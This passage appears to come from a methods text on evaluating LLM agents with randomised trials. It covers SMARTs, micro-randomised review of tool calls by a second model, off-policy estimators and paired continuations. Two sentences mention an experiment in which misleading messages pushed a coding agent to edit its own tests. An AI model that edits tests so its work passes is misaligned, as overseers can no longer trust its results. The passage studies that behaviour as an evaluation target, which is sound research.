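### When the agent ignores the instruction

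Participants do not always receive or follow the treatment assigned to them. In ADAPT-R, navigators reached 102 of their 110 patients. In the group assigned to stop receiving text messages, 17 of 209 patients still received more than four. Geng and colleagues analysed all patients in the groups to which they were assigned.

There seem to be no published figures on how often agents ignore an instruction to re-plan, so a trial should measure this. Runs in which the agent ignores the instruction should stay in their assigned group, because leaving them out can make a policy appear to perform better than it ever could.

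Suppose half of B's failures come from easy tasks and half from hard ones. Re-planning rescues 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, while retrying rescues 20% and none. These rates average 70% and 10%, as before. On easy tasks the agent always follows the instruction to re-plan, but in 40% of the hard ones it repeats the failed call. The 100 runs assigned to re-plan then turn out as follows:

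| Task and response | Runs | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, re-planned | 50 | 45 |
| Hard, re-planned | 30 | 15 |
| Hard, repeated the call | 20 | 0 |

Counting all 100 runs gives a rescue rate of 60% and a policy value of 0.80, which is what a company would get from a harness that sends the instruction. Counting only the 80 runs that re-planned gives a rescue rate of 75% and a policy value of 0.875. This is higher than the 0.85 the policy would achieve if the agent always obeyed, because the excluded runs were all hard tasks.

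An evaluator who wants the effect of re-planning itself can divide the difference between the assigned groups by the share of runs that followed the instruction. Here the groups' rescue rates are 60% and 10%, and 80% of the runs re-planned:

(0.60 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.625

Re-planning therefore raised the rescue rate by 62.5 points in the runs where the agent obeyed. This calculation assumes that agents in the retry group never re-plan unprompted and that the instruction helps only by causing a re-plan. The second assumption is doubtful if the message also contains useful information about the error.

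The harness could instead enforce the instruction by blocking any repeat of the failed call. This would raise compliance, but it would also prevent the agent from retrying when that was the right response. Blocking repeats is a different policy, so the evaluator should test it as a separate option.

### Adding a third stage

In the 800-run trial, 244 runs fail again after the follow-up, and the harness could randomise them once more. It might ask for another plan in half of them and hand the other half to a stronger model. The trial would then have eight embedded policies. Runs that reach the third stage would have a weight of 8, because three assignments must now agree with the policy.

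After B and a re-plan, 30 runs have still failed, so 15 go to the stronger model. Suppose it rescues six of them. The value of "start with B, then re-plan, then use the stronger model" is

(2 × 200 + 4 × 70 + 8 × 6) / 800 = 0.91

This estimate is sensitive to the outcomes of individual runs. The last group has only 15 runs, so each additional rescue would raise the policy's value by one percentage point.

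At the third stage, researchers can re-randomise participants according to whether they kept to their treatment, not only after another failure. For instance, when an agent ignores a request to re-plan, the harness could randomise between giving a firmer instruction and blocking the repeated call. This would test remedies for non-compliance within the same trial.

Each extra stage leaves fewer runs for each option. A fourth stage would divide the nine runs that still failed with the stronger model, leaving four or five per option. Since an agent can make dozens of tool calls in a run, a SMART of practical size can cover only the few decisions that the evaluator expects to matter most.

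## Randomising at every decision point within a run

A SMART tracks each sequence of decisions separately, so it runs short of data after three or four stages. A micro-randomised trial also randomises repeatedly within each run, but it pools decisions of the same kind and estimates the average effect of intervening at one of them. Pooling makes it practical for runs with dozens of similar decisions.

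*Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) proposed this design for evaluating phone apps that encourage healthy behaviour. Its main example was HeartSteps, an app that prompts people to walk more. At five set times a day, the app had a 40% chance of suggesting some activity, which gave 210 random choices per person over six weeks. The app sent nothing if the person was driving or already walking, and the analysis compared only the moments when a suggestion was possible.

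The short-term outcome was the number of steps a person took in the hour after each choice. Because each choice had its own result, the researchers could compare moments when a person received a suggestion with moments when the same person did not. They calculated that 43 participants would be enough to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, even if people were available only half the time. An ordinary two-group trial with one measurement per person would need about 3,100 people to detect an effect of that size.

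An agent's tool calls resemble those five daily moments. In one conversation, a customer-service agent might look up two orders, check a product and change an address. At each call, the harness can randomise whether to intervene.

The main difference is the outcome. According to *MCMTC*, a framework for choosing trial designs for digital interventions, SMARTs measure long-term effects and micro-randomised trials measure short-term ones. For agents, the final outcome is the better measure. Immediate results, such as whether the next call returns an error, can favour the wrong action, as they did for actions A and B in the worked example. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (Qian, 2025) extended the analysis of micro-randomised trials to outcomes measured at the end of a study. When the method was applied to HeartSteps, the results suggested that early prompts did more for long-term habits than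 late ones, even though the late ones came closer to the final measurement.

Using the final outcome makes the trial less efficient. All the calls in a run share one success or failure, so the evaluator has to compare calls across runs rather than within them. Each run still contributes to the estimate for every type of call it contains, so one set of runs can test interventions on lookups, cancellations and refunds at the same time.

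### Randomising the review of tool calls

Sawarni and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, used this design in the experiments mentioned earlier, in which a second model reviews some of an agent's tool calls. Each run went as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call. The harness freezes it, recording the call and the history so far without executing anything.
2. The harness assigns the call to review or direct execution, each with probability one half.
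3. Under direct execution, the call goes ahead unchanged. Under review, the second model approves the call, replaces it or suggests a message to the user.
4. The agent continues, and the harness repeats the procedure at the next proposed call.
5. When the run ends, the benchmark scores the final outcome.

Freezing the call before the random assignment protects the comparison from bias. Suppose the agent proposes to cancel an order and the reviewer replaces the cancellation with a lookup. If the evaluator grouped calls by what the harness executed, this call would leave the cancellation group because of the review. The remaining reviewed cancellations would mostly be those the reviewer found nothing wrong with. Sawarni and colleagues therefore group calls by the agent's original proposal, which the assignment cannot affect. The same rule applies to any other information used to divide up the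 results, such as the number of earlier errors.

Earlier reviews can change which calls the agent proposes later, and how many. This does not bias the comparison at a later call, because the harness makes a new random choice for each call after the agent has proposed it.

### Three ways to value a review

The value of reviewing a call depends on what happens afterwards. If another review later in the run would catch the same mistake, the first review adds little. Sawarni and colleagues therefore define the blip effect of a review for a given policy π that governs all later reviews:

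b(h; π) = E[Yₜ(1; π) − Yₜ(0; π) | Hₜ = h]

Yₜ(1; π) is the final outcome if the harness reviews the call at decision *t* and then follows π, and Yₜ(0; π) is the final outcome if it executes the call directly and then follows π. The blip is the average difference between these outcomes for runs with history *h*. The researchers average the blip over a group of similar decisions, such as all proposed cancellations, to get a usable number.

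They estimate three quantities:

| Quantity | Comparison | Later reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Blip with randomised continuation | Review this call, or execute it directly | Still random, as in the experiment |
| Blip with no later intervention | Review this call, or execute it directly | None |
| Policy gain | Review every call of a given type throughout the run, or never review anything | Set by the policy |

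A constructed case shows how far these can differ. An agent makes two calls in each run. The first is wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong first call ruins the task unless somebody corrects it. Reviewing the first call halves the error rate to 10%. Reviewing the second call catches 80% of any errors that have survived from the first. In a trial of 400 runs that randomises both reviews, the expected results are:

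| First call | Second call | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 80 of 100 |
| Reviewed | Direct | 90 of 100 |
| Direct | Reviewed | 96 of 100 |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 98 of 100 |

The value of the first review is then

- 90 − 80 = 10 points if there is no later review
- 94 − 88 = 6 points if a coin flip decides the later review
- 98 − 96 = 2 points if there is always a later review

The middle line averages over both versions of the second call. More generally, if the chance of a later review is *p*, the first review is worth 10 × (1 − 0.8*p*) points. All three figures are correct, but they apply to different chances of a later review. If a team relied on the 10-point figure and added the first review to a harness that already reviewed the second call, it would gain only 2 points.

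Compared with never reviewing, the policy gains are 10 points for reviewing only the first call, 16 for reviewing only the second and 18 for reviewing both. Adding up blips does not reliably give these figures. With no later intervention, the first review's blip is 10 points. The second review's blip is 12, because half of the runs in the trial have already had their first call reviewed, leaving an average error rate of 15% that the second review can reduce. These blips sum to 22, 4 points more than the gain from reviewing both calls. The blips with randomised continuation, 6 and 12, add up to 18, but only because there are exactly two calls and each review is randomised at even odds.

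A policy gain is an average over all runs, so runs with no decision for the policy to make dilute it, as in the order-lookup test. The blips are averages over decisions, so a run with nine lookups counts nine times as much as a run with one. If half the runs have nine lookups and gain nothing from review, while the other half have one lookup and gain 10 points from reviewing it, the average blip is only 1 point. This is the right figure for a company that pays for each review and cannot tell the two kinds of run apart. If the history distinguishes them, the company should estimate the blips separately for each kind.

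The quantity an evaluator needs depends on the decision. Policy gain suits a standing rule, such as "review every cancellation". The blip with no later intervention suits a one-off check, such as when a human supervisor can step in only once. The blip with randomised continuation rarely matches a real plan, because few companies would go on reviewing calls at random. But later reviews were random in every run of the trial, so the evaluator can estimate this blip directly by comparing reviewed calls with unreviewed ones, without assuming anything about how reviews interact.

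The other two quantities are much harder to estimate in long runs. In the constructed case, half of the runs had no later review. If ten more calls follow, only one run in 1,024 has no later review by chance, or about two runs in a trial of 2,000. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate these quantities with statistical models of how the blip varies with the history.

### Results from a simulated shop and a simulated phone

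The researchers tested reviews in the simulated shop of τ-bench Retail and on ToolSandbox's simulated phone.

| | τ-bench Retail | ToolSandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 114 original tasks and 114 variants | 129 scenarios, each with 8 sets of tools |
| Runs of each | 10 | 3 |
| Total runs per agent | 2,280 | 3,096 |
| Tools | 16 | 33 |
| Final outcome | Task succeeds or fails | Score with partial credit |

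Both benchmarks used the same two agents, one on GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning and one on Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort. The reviewer was GPT-6 Luna with high reasoning effort. In the shop, it received the rules, the conversation and the frozen call, with instructions to check details such as the customer's identity, the call's arguments and whether the customer had confirmed the change. It could not query the database.

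In the shop setting with GPT-5 nano, reviewing a call raised task success whether the call changed records or only read them. Among the read calls, the benefit was clear for identifying the customer and retrieving order details, but not for browsing the catalogue. The agent may base all its later actions on a wrong lookup, which could explain why reviewing lookups helps.

For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviews had an average effect close to zero across all read calls. For calls that retrieved account details, the estimated effect was positive and its 95% interval excluded zero. A company that looked only at the overall average might have decided not to review any read calls.

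ToolSandbox produced a similar contrast for GPT-5 nano:

| Calls reviewed | Blip with randomised continuation (score points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All time and calculation tools | +1.8 | −0.2 to 3.8 |
| The tool that converts a date and time into a timestamp | +6.9 | 1.2 to 12.6 |

Sawarni and colleagues consider the timestamp tool a promising target for review, although the result for its whole group is inconclusive. The two intervals overlap, so the data do not show that reviewing this tool is more useful than reviewing the others in its group. The figures are also based on the assumption that half of the later calls get a review, and reviewing only timestamp calls could do better or worse per call.

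Effects differed across the phone's functions and between the two agents, and estimates for rarely used tools were very imprecise, as expected with this design. In a trial of 2,280 runs where about half succeed, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points for a type of call that appears once in every run, and about ±13 points for one that appears in only a tenth of runs. These margins are rough, and adjusting for differences between runs would narrow them somewhat.

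For GPT-5 nano in the shop, the researchers also estimated the gain from nine policies that each review one type of call. All nine estimates were positive, and separate runs under those policies gave broadly similar results. Researchers can use the same design to test harmful interventions, such as the messages in the earlier example that encouraged a coding agent to edit its tests.

### How far to trust the estimates

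The timestamp result is one of 49 in the ToolSandbox analysis, which gives a 95% interval for each group of calls with no adjustment for the others. Even if reviews had no effect anywhere, two or three of these intervals would be expected to exclude zero by chance. Correcting for the 33 individual tools would widen the timestamp interval to roughly −2 to 16 points, which includes zero. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing selected tools in new randomised trials. They also suggest publishing blip estimates as a leaderboard, so that companies can see which actions most need checking. The top entries will tend to be overestimates, because actions are more likely to rank highly when chance has inflated their estimates.

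It is also unclear how well the results apply to stronger agents. Both agents used small models with little reasoning, and a newer model with high reasoning effort checked their work, so some of the benefit may come from letting a better model make the decision. Review could also do more harm than good as agents improve. If a reviewer corrects half of the wrong calls but spoils 2% of the right ones, reviewing 100 calls from an agent that gets 20% wrong prevents 10 errors and causes 1.6. For an agent that gets 2% wrong, it prevents one error and causes about two. The researchers say that experiments with frontier agents on harder tasks would show whether the effects shrink.

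The estimates that rely on models also depend on a list of features that the researchers chose by hand to summarise the long text of a run's history. For the shop, the effect model had 24 inputs, including which tools the agent proposed, whether an earlier call had returned an error, and whether the customer had used a phrase such as "go ahead". If the value of a review depends on something these features miss, such as a customer who has changed their mind, the estimates for no later intervention and for policy gain can be wrong, and their intervals too narrow. For ToolSandbox, the researchers chose the model's structure after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals don't account for that choice. The blip with randomised continuation avoids these problems because the harness itself set the odds of review.

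To detect decision points that depend on the meaning of the text, such as an agent becoming overconfident, the harness would need another model. The detector's mistakes would not bias the comparison, as long as the random assignment came after the detection. But the result would cover only the moments that the detector flagged, including false alarms, and not the ones it missed.

### Randomising a re-plan prompt instead

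The same design could test whether prompting an agent to re-plan helps. After each failed call, the harness would randomly add either a request for a new plan or a neutral message of similar length.

Randomising only after failed calls would give far fewer decision points than randomising at every call, since most calls succeed. Klasnja and colleagues advise against using micro-randomised trials for very rare events. The order-lookup test counts at most two failed lookups per run, so randomising after each one would in effect be a SMART. The micro-randomised design is more useful for tasks with repeated failures, such as fixing a program that has to pass a long list of tests.

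If re-planning works, the runs it rescues stop failing, so later failures would also come increasingly from hard tasks. Klasnja and colleagues describe the same shift in HeartSteps, where the people who benefit most may already be out walking when the next suggestion is due. The comparison at each failure remains fair, but a smaller effect at the fourth failure than at the first might only mean that the remaining tasks are harder. Reporting the effect separately for each failure is therefore better than relying on one average.

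An agent can ignore a prompt to re-plan, whereas the harness can enforce a reviewer's replacement call. As in the proposed SMART, the trial would therefore measure the effect of asking the agent to re-plan, which may differ from the effect of re-planning itself. A prompt is useful for studying re-planning because it need not bring in a stronger model's judgement. Without that judgement, any improvement would have to come from the agent making better use of information it already had.

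Prompts may also interfere with one another. A request for a new plan stays in the conversation and can influence everything that follows, and a second request soon afterwards may disrupt a plan that was about to work. Qian shows that when treatments in quick succession weaken each other, the measured effect depends on how often the trial gives them. Suppose a prompt is worth 8 points on its own, but each pair of prompts at consecutive failures costs 5 points. For a failure with another on either side, the average effect is 8 − 10*p*, where *p* is the chance of a prompt:

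| Chance of a prompt at each failure | Average effect of one prompt |
|---|---|
| 20% | +6 points |
| 50% | +3 points |
| 80% | 0 points |

An evaluator who used even odds would get an estimate of 3 points and might conclude that prompts are of little use, when prompting after only some failures could be worthwhile and prompting after every failure could do harm. The trial should therefore prompt about as often as the harness would in practice, or the evaluator should estimate the gain of the intended policy instead.

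A team might want to test a third option, such as having the harness repeat the failed call. When a trial compares two versions of an intervention with no intervention, Klasnja and colleagues suggest giving no intervention half of the time. Here, the harness would pass on only the error half of the time and use each of the other two options a quarter of the time. This split gives the most power to detect whether intervening helps at all, but less power to tell the two interventions apart. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) covers sample sizes for trials with several options and short-term outcomes. For an agent's final outcome, the evaluator could instead simulate the trial in advance to estimate how many runs it needs.

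## Estimating a policy's value from runs that followed other policies

In a micro-randomised trial, a coin flip decides each intervention, so every run follows a policy that no company would use. A company wants to know the value of a sensible rule, such as "review every cancellation and nothing else". Off-policy evaluation estimates this value from runs that followed a different policy. The same runs can be used to evaluate many candidate rules, including rules written after the trial. The proposed SMART did this on a small scale with its weights of 2 and 4, but agents that make dozens of decisions need other methods.

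### Four conditions

Sawarni and colleagues list four conditions under which we can use randomised runs to estimate the value of another policy. Each condition has a practical meaning for agents and can fail.

| Condition | Meaning in an agent trial | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | An option has the same effect whether the trial or the target policy chose it | The provider updates the reviewing model mid-study, so "review" means two different things |
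| Sequential randomisation | Given the recorded history, the assignment is unrelated to how the run would otherwise turn out | The harness skips reviews when its servers are busy, and busy servers also make tools time out |
| Positivity | Every option the target policy would choose had some chance of assignment at that point | A safety rule sends every refund to review, so no run shows what happens without one |
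| No interference | One run's assignments do not affect another run's outcome | Runs share a database, and one run buys the last item that another needs |

A harness that flips a coin at every decision guarantees sequential randomisation and positivity. The other two conditions depend on how the evaluator sets up the trial. Giving each run a fresh copy of the database prevents interference through stored records, and fixing the model versions keeps the options consistent. If the agent's own model changes halfway through, reviewed and unreviewed calls remain comparable because the harness kept randomising after the change, but the estimate then averages over the old and new versions of the agent.

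An option can also vary by design. In the coding experiment with contradictory tests, a model wrote some of the misleading messages, and the harness substituted a scripted message when the model failed to write one. Sawarni and colleagues kept the original assignment in those cases, so their result applies to that mixture of messages.

More data from the same policy cannot fix a failure of positivity. Suppose 10% of runs involve a refund and the harness reviews all of them. Under a policy that never reviews refunds, these runs might all succeed or all fail, so even a million logged runs would leave a range of 10 percentage points for that policy's success rate.

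### Weighting the runs that match

The probability of a particular run is a product with two kinds of factor for each decision. One is the chance that the harness assigns option *Aₜ*, given the history *Hₜ*. The other is the chance of everything that happens before the next decision, such as the agent's next message and the tool's reply. Let *g* be the trial's random assignment and π the policy of interest. Replacing *g* with π changes only the assignment chances. Dividing the run's probability under π by its probability under *g* therefore cancels everything else and leaves the cumulative importance weight:

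W = ∏ₜ π(Aₜ | Hₜ) / g(Aₜ | Hₜ)

The policy value is the average weighted outcome in the trial:

V(π) = E_g[W × Y]

For a fixed rule, the numerator is 1 at each decision where the run's action matches the rule's and 0 where it does not, so a single mismatch gives the whole run a weight of zero.

The constructed case from the previous section shows the calculation. Each of its 400 runs had two calls, and the harness randomised whether each call was reviewed. The policy "review only the first call" matches 100 of these runs, and 90 of them succeeded. Each matching run has a weight of 4, so the policy's estimated value is 4 × 90 / 400 = 0.90.

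The amount of usable data falls quickly as runs get longer. The table shows this for a trial of 2,280 runs, the size of the simulated-shop experiment, assuming every run has the same number of decisions. The margins are rough and assume that half of the runs succeed.

| Decisions per run | Weight of a matching run | Runs expected to match | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 570 | ±4 points |
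| 5 | 32 | 71 | ±12 points |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | Too few runs to estimate |

With ten decisions, each matching success adds 1,024 / 2,280, or 0.45, to the estimated success rate, so three would bring it to 135%. Montoya and colleagues explain in their lecture that a "stabilised" version, which divides by the total of the weights instead of the number of runs, varies less and keeps the estimate between 0 and 1. Here it would give 100% instead of 135%, but the estimate would still come from only three runs.

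A rule that reviews only cancellations has the same problem, because it must also let every other call go ahead without review. A run counts only if the coin flips for those calls also match the rule.

One solution is to choose review probabilities closer to what the policies of interest would do. If the harness reviewed each call with 10% probability, about 795 of the 2,280 ten-call runs would match "never review", and about 88 would match a policy of reviewing only one particular call. But almost none would match "review everything", so the evaluator has to know in advance which kinds of policy matter.

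### Predicting the outcome backwards

Weighting ignores every run that departs from the policy. Backward regression can learn from those runs too. Statisticians derive it from Robins's "g-formula", and researchers in reinforcement learning use a version called fitted Q-evaluation. With two decisions, it works as follows:

1. Fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the history at the second decision and the option assigned there.
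2. Use the model to predict each run's outcome if the second decision had followed the policy.
3. Fit another model that predicts the results of step 2 from the history at the first decision and the option assigned there.
4. Use this model to predict each run's outcome if the first decision had also followed the policy, and average over all runs.

In symbols,

Q₂(H₂) = E[Y | H₂, A₂ = π(H₂)]

Q₁(H₁) = E[Q₂(H₂) | H₁, A₁ = π(H₁)]

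V(π) = E[Q₁(H₁)]

In the constructed case, step 2 predicts a success rate of 0.90 for all 200 runs whose first call was reviewed, including the 100 runs that weighting would have discarded, whose second call was also reviewed. The final estimate is again 0.90.

The method assumes that the predictions are correct, which is hard to achieve when the history is a long conversation. In simulations based on the ADAPT-R trial, Montoya and colleagues found that backward regression with machine learning was off by as much as 1.4 percentage points on average, usually more than the other methods they tested. They add that there is no valid theory for calculating its uncertainty when the predictions come from flexible machine learning. Backward regression will also produce an answer when positivity fails, by extrapolating from the options that the trial did assign, and the output doesn't show when this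 has happened.

### Correcting predictions with weights

Doubly robust methods start from the predictions and use weights to correct their errors. For two decisions, the estimate is the average over all runs of

Q₁ + W₁ × (Q₂ − Q₁) + W₂ × (Y − Q₂)

where W₁ is the weight after the first decision and W₂ the weight after both. The name refers to the fact that the estimate is right in large samples if either the assignment odds or the predictions are right. In a randomised trial the harness set the odds, so bad predictions cost precision but do not bias the result.

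Suppose the models in the constructed case predict 0.5 for every run. The estimate starts at 0.5, and the middle term is zero. The 100 matching runs had 90 successes, but the models predicted 50, so the last term adds 4 × 40 / 400 = 0.40. The result is 0.90, as before. Accurate predictions would make the corrections smaller, so the weights would magnify less noise.

Sawarni and colleagues used the one-decision version, augmented inverse probability weighting, to estimate the effect of reviewing a call when later reviews stay random. Each call gets a score,

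D = m₁ − m₀ + (A / e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − A) / (1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without a review, A is 1 if the harness assigned a review and 0 if not, and e is the chance of review. The average score estimates the effect. Since later reviews stay random, only one assignment needs a weight. At even odds that weight is 2, however long the run is.

For a complete policy, the weights still multiply across decisions. With ten decisions, the last correction would come from about two runs, each with a weight of 1,024. Doubly robust methods protect against bad predictions, but they don't increase the number of runs that match the policy.

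### Modelling only the effect of each review

To evaluate policies over long runs, Sawarni and colleagues used a structural nested mean model. It describes only the blip effect, which they assume is a weighted sum of their hand-chosen features of the history:

b(h; π) = β₁f₁(h) + β₂f₂(h) + …

A procedure called g-estimation finds the coefficients β by working back from the end of the run:

1. At the last decision, compare runs assigned to review with runs assigned to direct execution. The difference is the blip.
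2. Adjust each outcome to what it would have been, on average, if the last decision had followed the policy. Subtract the blip if the run had a review that the policy would not have ordered, and add it if the run missed one that the policy would have ordered.
3. Repeat the comparison at the decision before, using the adjusted outcomes.

The same adjustments then turn the observed outcomes into a policy value:

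V(π) = E_g[Y + Σₜ (π(Hₜ) − Aₜ) × b(Hₜ; π)]

Here π(Hₜ) is 1 if the policy would review the call and 0 if it would not, and Aₜ records what the trial did.

Reviewing the second call adds 16 points if the first call went ahead directly (96 versus 80 successes per 100 runs) and 8 points if the first call was reviewed (98 versus 90). The policy "review only the first call" never reviews the second, so the evaluator subtracts these gains. That leaves 80 successes per 100 runs where the first call was direct and 90 where it was reviewed, so the blip at the first call is 10 points.

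| First call | Second call | Observed successes per 100 | First-call correction | Second-call correction | Corrected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Direct | 80 | +10 | 0 | 90 |
| Reviewed | Direct | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Direct | Reviewed | 96 | +10 | −16 | 90 |
| Reviewed | Reviewed | 98 | 0 | −8 | 90 |

All 400 runs now contribute, and no run has to follow the policy from start to finish. In the shop experiment, similar calls share the same coefficients, which makes long runs manageable. Sawarni and colleagues fitted separate coefficients for four phases of a conversation: before the agent identifies the customer, after it does so, after it reads an order or the catalogue, and after it changes a record. They also fitted a separate model for each policy, because the effect of a review depends on what happens later.

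The constructed case also shows how much a missing feature can matter. If the blip model left out whether the first call was reviewed, it would estimate a gain of 12 points for every review of the second call, the average of 16 and 8. Carrying that figure back gives a value of 0.88 for reviewing only the first call and 0.82 for never reviewing. The estimated gain from reviewing the first call is then 6 points instead of 10, and a larger trial would make this estimate more precise without correcting it. Randomisation protects this method from errors in its other predictive models, but not from a blip model of the wrong form.

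### The check on nine review policies

To test the method, Sawarni and colleagues also ran the nine shop policies that each review one type of call, with 456 runs per policy. They compared each policy's gain over never reviewing, estimated directly from these runs, with the estimate from the 2,280 randomised runs. The two 95% intervals overlapped for all nine policies, and for eight the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the randomised runs.

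Testing the nine policies directly took 4,104 runs, not counting the reference runs, which had no reviews. Adding 456 reference runs would bring the total to 4,560, exactly twice the size of the randomised trial.

It is less clear whether the randomised trial was also more precise, because the paper plots the intervals without listing their widths. If about half the runs succeed, a direct comparison of two groups of 456 has a margin of error of roughly ±6.5 percentage points. Splitting 2,280 runs equally among the nine policies and the reference would widen the margin to about ±9 points. Model-based intervals have to be narrower than that to justify their extra assumptions.

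Overlapping intervals are also a fairly weak test. If both methods had margins of ±6.5 points, their intervals would overlap even if the estimates differed by up to 13 points. The check is therefore evidence against large errors in the blip model, but it could miss a bias of several points, which might be as large as the gain. The nine results are also not independent, because the estimates from the randomised runs all subtract the same figure for never reviewing. An error in that figure would shift all of them together.

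Running the policies directly is better when there are only a few of them. Running four policies and a reference 456 times each would also take 2,280 runs, but would require no model of the blips. The direct runs may be cheaper too, because the randomised trial sends half of all calls to an expensive reviewer, while a selective rule sends only one type of call.

Off-policy estimates become more useful as the number of policies grows. Sawarni and colleagues assessed reviews of 49 groups of calls on ToolSandbox using 3,096 runs per agent. Running a policy 456 times for each group would take 22,344 runs, not counting those for the reference. Off-policy estimates are also useful when a bad policy could harm real customers, though the randomised trial itself must be safe to run.

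### Why ordinary logs cannot replace randomisation

The same formulas may give wrong estimates when applied to the large logs companies already have of agents at work. In those logs, the agent usually chose what to do, and its reasons may also have affected the outcome.

Suppose an agent understood the error message in half of its failed lookups. Whether it understood a given message depends on internal reasoning that the log does not record.

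| Agent's unrecorded state | How often it re-plans | Success if it re-plans | Success if it retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the error | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Did not understand it | 20% | 30% | 20% |

Re-planning raises success by 10 points in both rows. But in the log, 62% of the runs that re-planned succeeded, compared with 28% of those that retried, a gap of 34 points. Most of this gap is due to confounding, because agents that understood the error were more likely to re-plan. If the harness had chosen between the two options at random, both groups would have had the same share of agents that understood the error, and the gap would have been 10 points.

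Collecting more logs would only make the estimate of 34 points more precise. Frauen and colleagues therefore distinguish between whether an effect can be determined from the data at all and how precisely it can be estimated. Where hidden causes are plausible, they suggest sensitivity analysis, which estimates how large the bias could be.

Logs often fail on positivity as well. *Learning What to Skip* (2026) considers systems of several agents in which every component always ran, and proves that it is impossible to tell from their logs whether skipping a component would be safe. The same logs could come from a world where skipping never makes the result worse or from one where it sometimes does. Without further assumptions, telling the two apart requires runs that skip the component.

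A small experiment can make logs more useful. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) studies users who choose their own language model. A reader who likes concise prose may pick a model known for it and then rate it highly, so the model looks better in the log than other readers would find it. Jin and Syrgkanis combine the log with a small trial that assigns models at random and with replays of each model on stored inputs. They prove that, under their assumptions, the trial and the replays are enough to identify each model's value. The log can help only by reducing the estimation error.

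This result does not apply directly to agents. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict it to single responses, because over several rounds a user's hidden state can also influence what the model generates. This can happen in a customer-service conversation.

Logs are still a good source of ideas about which decisions matter. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) recommends treating a cause inferred from logs as a hypothesis and testing it with repeated interventions, since a single successful replay could be luck.

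### Evaluating a new model from old runs

Replacing the agent's model is much harder to evaluate from old runs than changing a rule in the harness. If only a harness rule changes, the model's probability of producing each piece of text stays the same and cancels out of the importance weight. A new model changes those probabilities, so the weight has to include the ratio of the two models' probabilities for every piece of text in the run. This problem remains even if the log has no hidden causes.

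In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how agents would perform on four benchmarks using only runs by other models. The probability ratios for whole runs spanned roughly 16 to 30 orders of magnitude. The researchers compared the standard methods with their own, which trains a model on the logged runs to simulate the environment's replies, then runs the new agent in that simulation.

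| Method | Mean rank correlation with real performance |
|---|---|
| Simulated environment | 0.82 |
| Stabilised weighting | 0.48 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.10 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 |
| Plain weighting | −0.61 |

The weighting methods did badly even though the researchers gave them the logging model's probabilities, which evaluators often cannot obtain. Liu and colleagues attribute some of the apparent success of stabilised weighting to ties caused by numbers too small for the computer to represent.

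The simulation result is promising, but the test was fairly easy. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions of one agent, which differed in how often a random action replaced the agent's choice, from never to always. Telling these apart is probably easier than ranking two competent agents. The uncertainty is also large with so few versions, and in one comparison the 95% interval ran from −0.91 to 1.00. Even a correct ranking does not give the success rate. Liu and colleagues suggest using the simulation to rank candidates, then testing the best ones or those hardest to separate in a small number of real runs.

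Another approach is to add a few real runs where the logs are thinnest. Li, Bi and Ding (2026), in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, choose these runs by comparing how often the target policy reaches each combination of situation and action, *d*, with how often the combined data contain it, *q*. They minimise

Ψ = Σ d² / q

which equals 1 when the two match and grows without limit as the data miss something the policy does. Their bound on the squared error of the estimate is proportional to Ψ divided by the number of runs.

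Suppose each run has one decision, and the target policy takes a certain option half the time, while the old policy took it in only 1% of the logged runs. Ψ is then about 25, and more logs from the old policy would not change that. If new runs that always take this option make up a fifth of the combined data, Ψ falls to about 1.5.

Li and colleagues tested their method on a grid world, a simulated moon landing and driving data, where it gave more accurate estimates than using logs alone. They have not tested it on language-model agents. The method assumes that what happens next depends only on the current situation and action, so an evaluator would first have to reduce an agent's long text history to a manageable description of its current situation.

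## Comparing continuations from the same saved state

The methods in the previous section use other runs to estimate how a run would have gone under another option. With a software agent, an evaluator can often try both options on the same run, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. The evaluator saves the run's state at a decision point, continues from it once under each option and compares the outcomes.

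Both continuations share the same task, history and environment up to the decision, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The average difference over many saved states is the blip effect of the option, given the policy followed for the rest of the run.

### Rescue and harm

A pair of continuations, one with the intervention and one without, can end in four ways. Both may succeed, or both may fail. The intervention is a rescue if only the continuation with it succeeds, and a harm if only the continuation without it succeeds.

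Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, counted all four outcomes for an agent that had received out-of-date information. The intervention, called a refresh, was to query the environment again. One of their experiments covered 93 tasks:

| | Succeeds with refresh | Fails with refresh | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds without refresh | 59 | 4 | 63 |
| Fails without refresh | 15 | 15 | 30 |
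| Total | 74 | 19 | 93 |

Refreshing raised the number of successes from 63 to 74. This gain of 11 tasks is the 15 rescues minus the 4 harms. In general,

change in success rate = rescue rate − harm rate

A randomised trial that gave each run only one option would estimate the totals, 63 and 74 out of 93, but not the four cells inside the table. The same totals could come from anything between 11 rescues with no harms and 30 rescues with 19 harms. A larger trial would measure the totals more precisely without narrowing this range. Xiao and colleagues credit the general result to Tian and Pearl.

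The difference matters to a team deciding whether to refresh selectively. With 11 rescues and no harms, the team could refresh every time. If there were 30 rescues and 19 harms, a rule that predicted the harms could produce as many as 19 more successes than refreshing every time.

Pairing also makes the average difference more precise. For the 93 tasks above, its standard error is about 4.5 percentage points, compared with about 6.4 for two separate groups of 93 runs.

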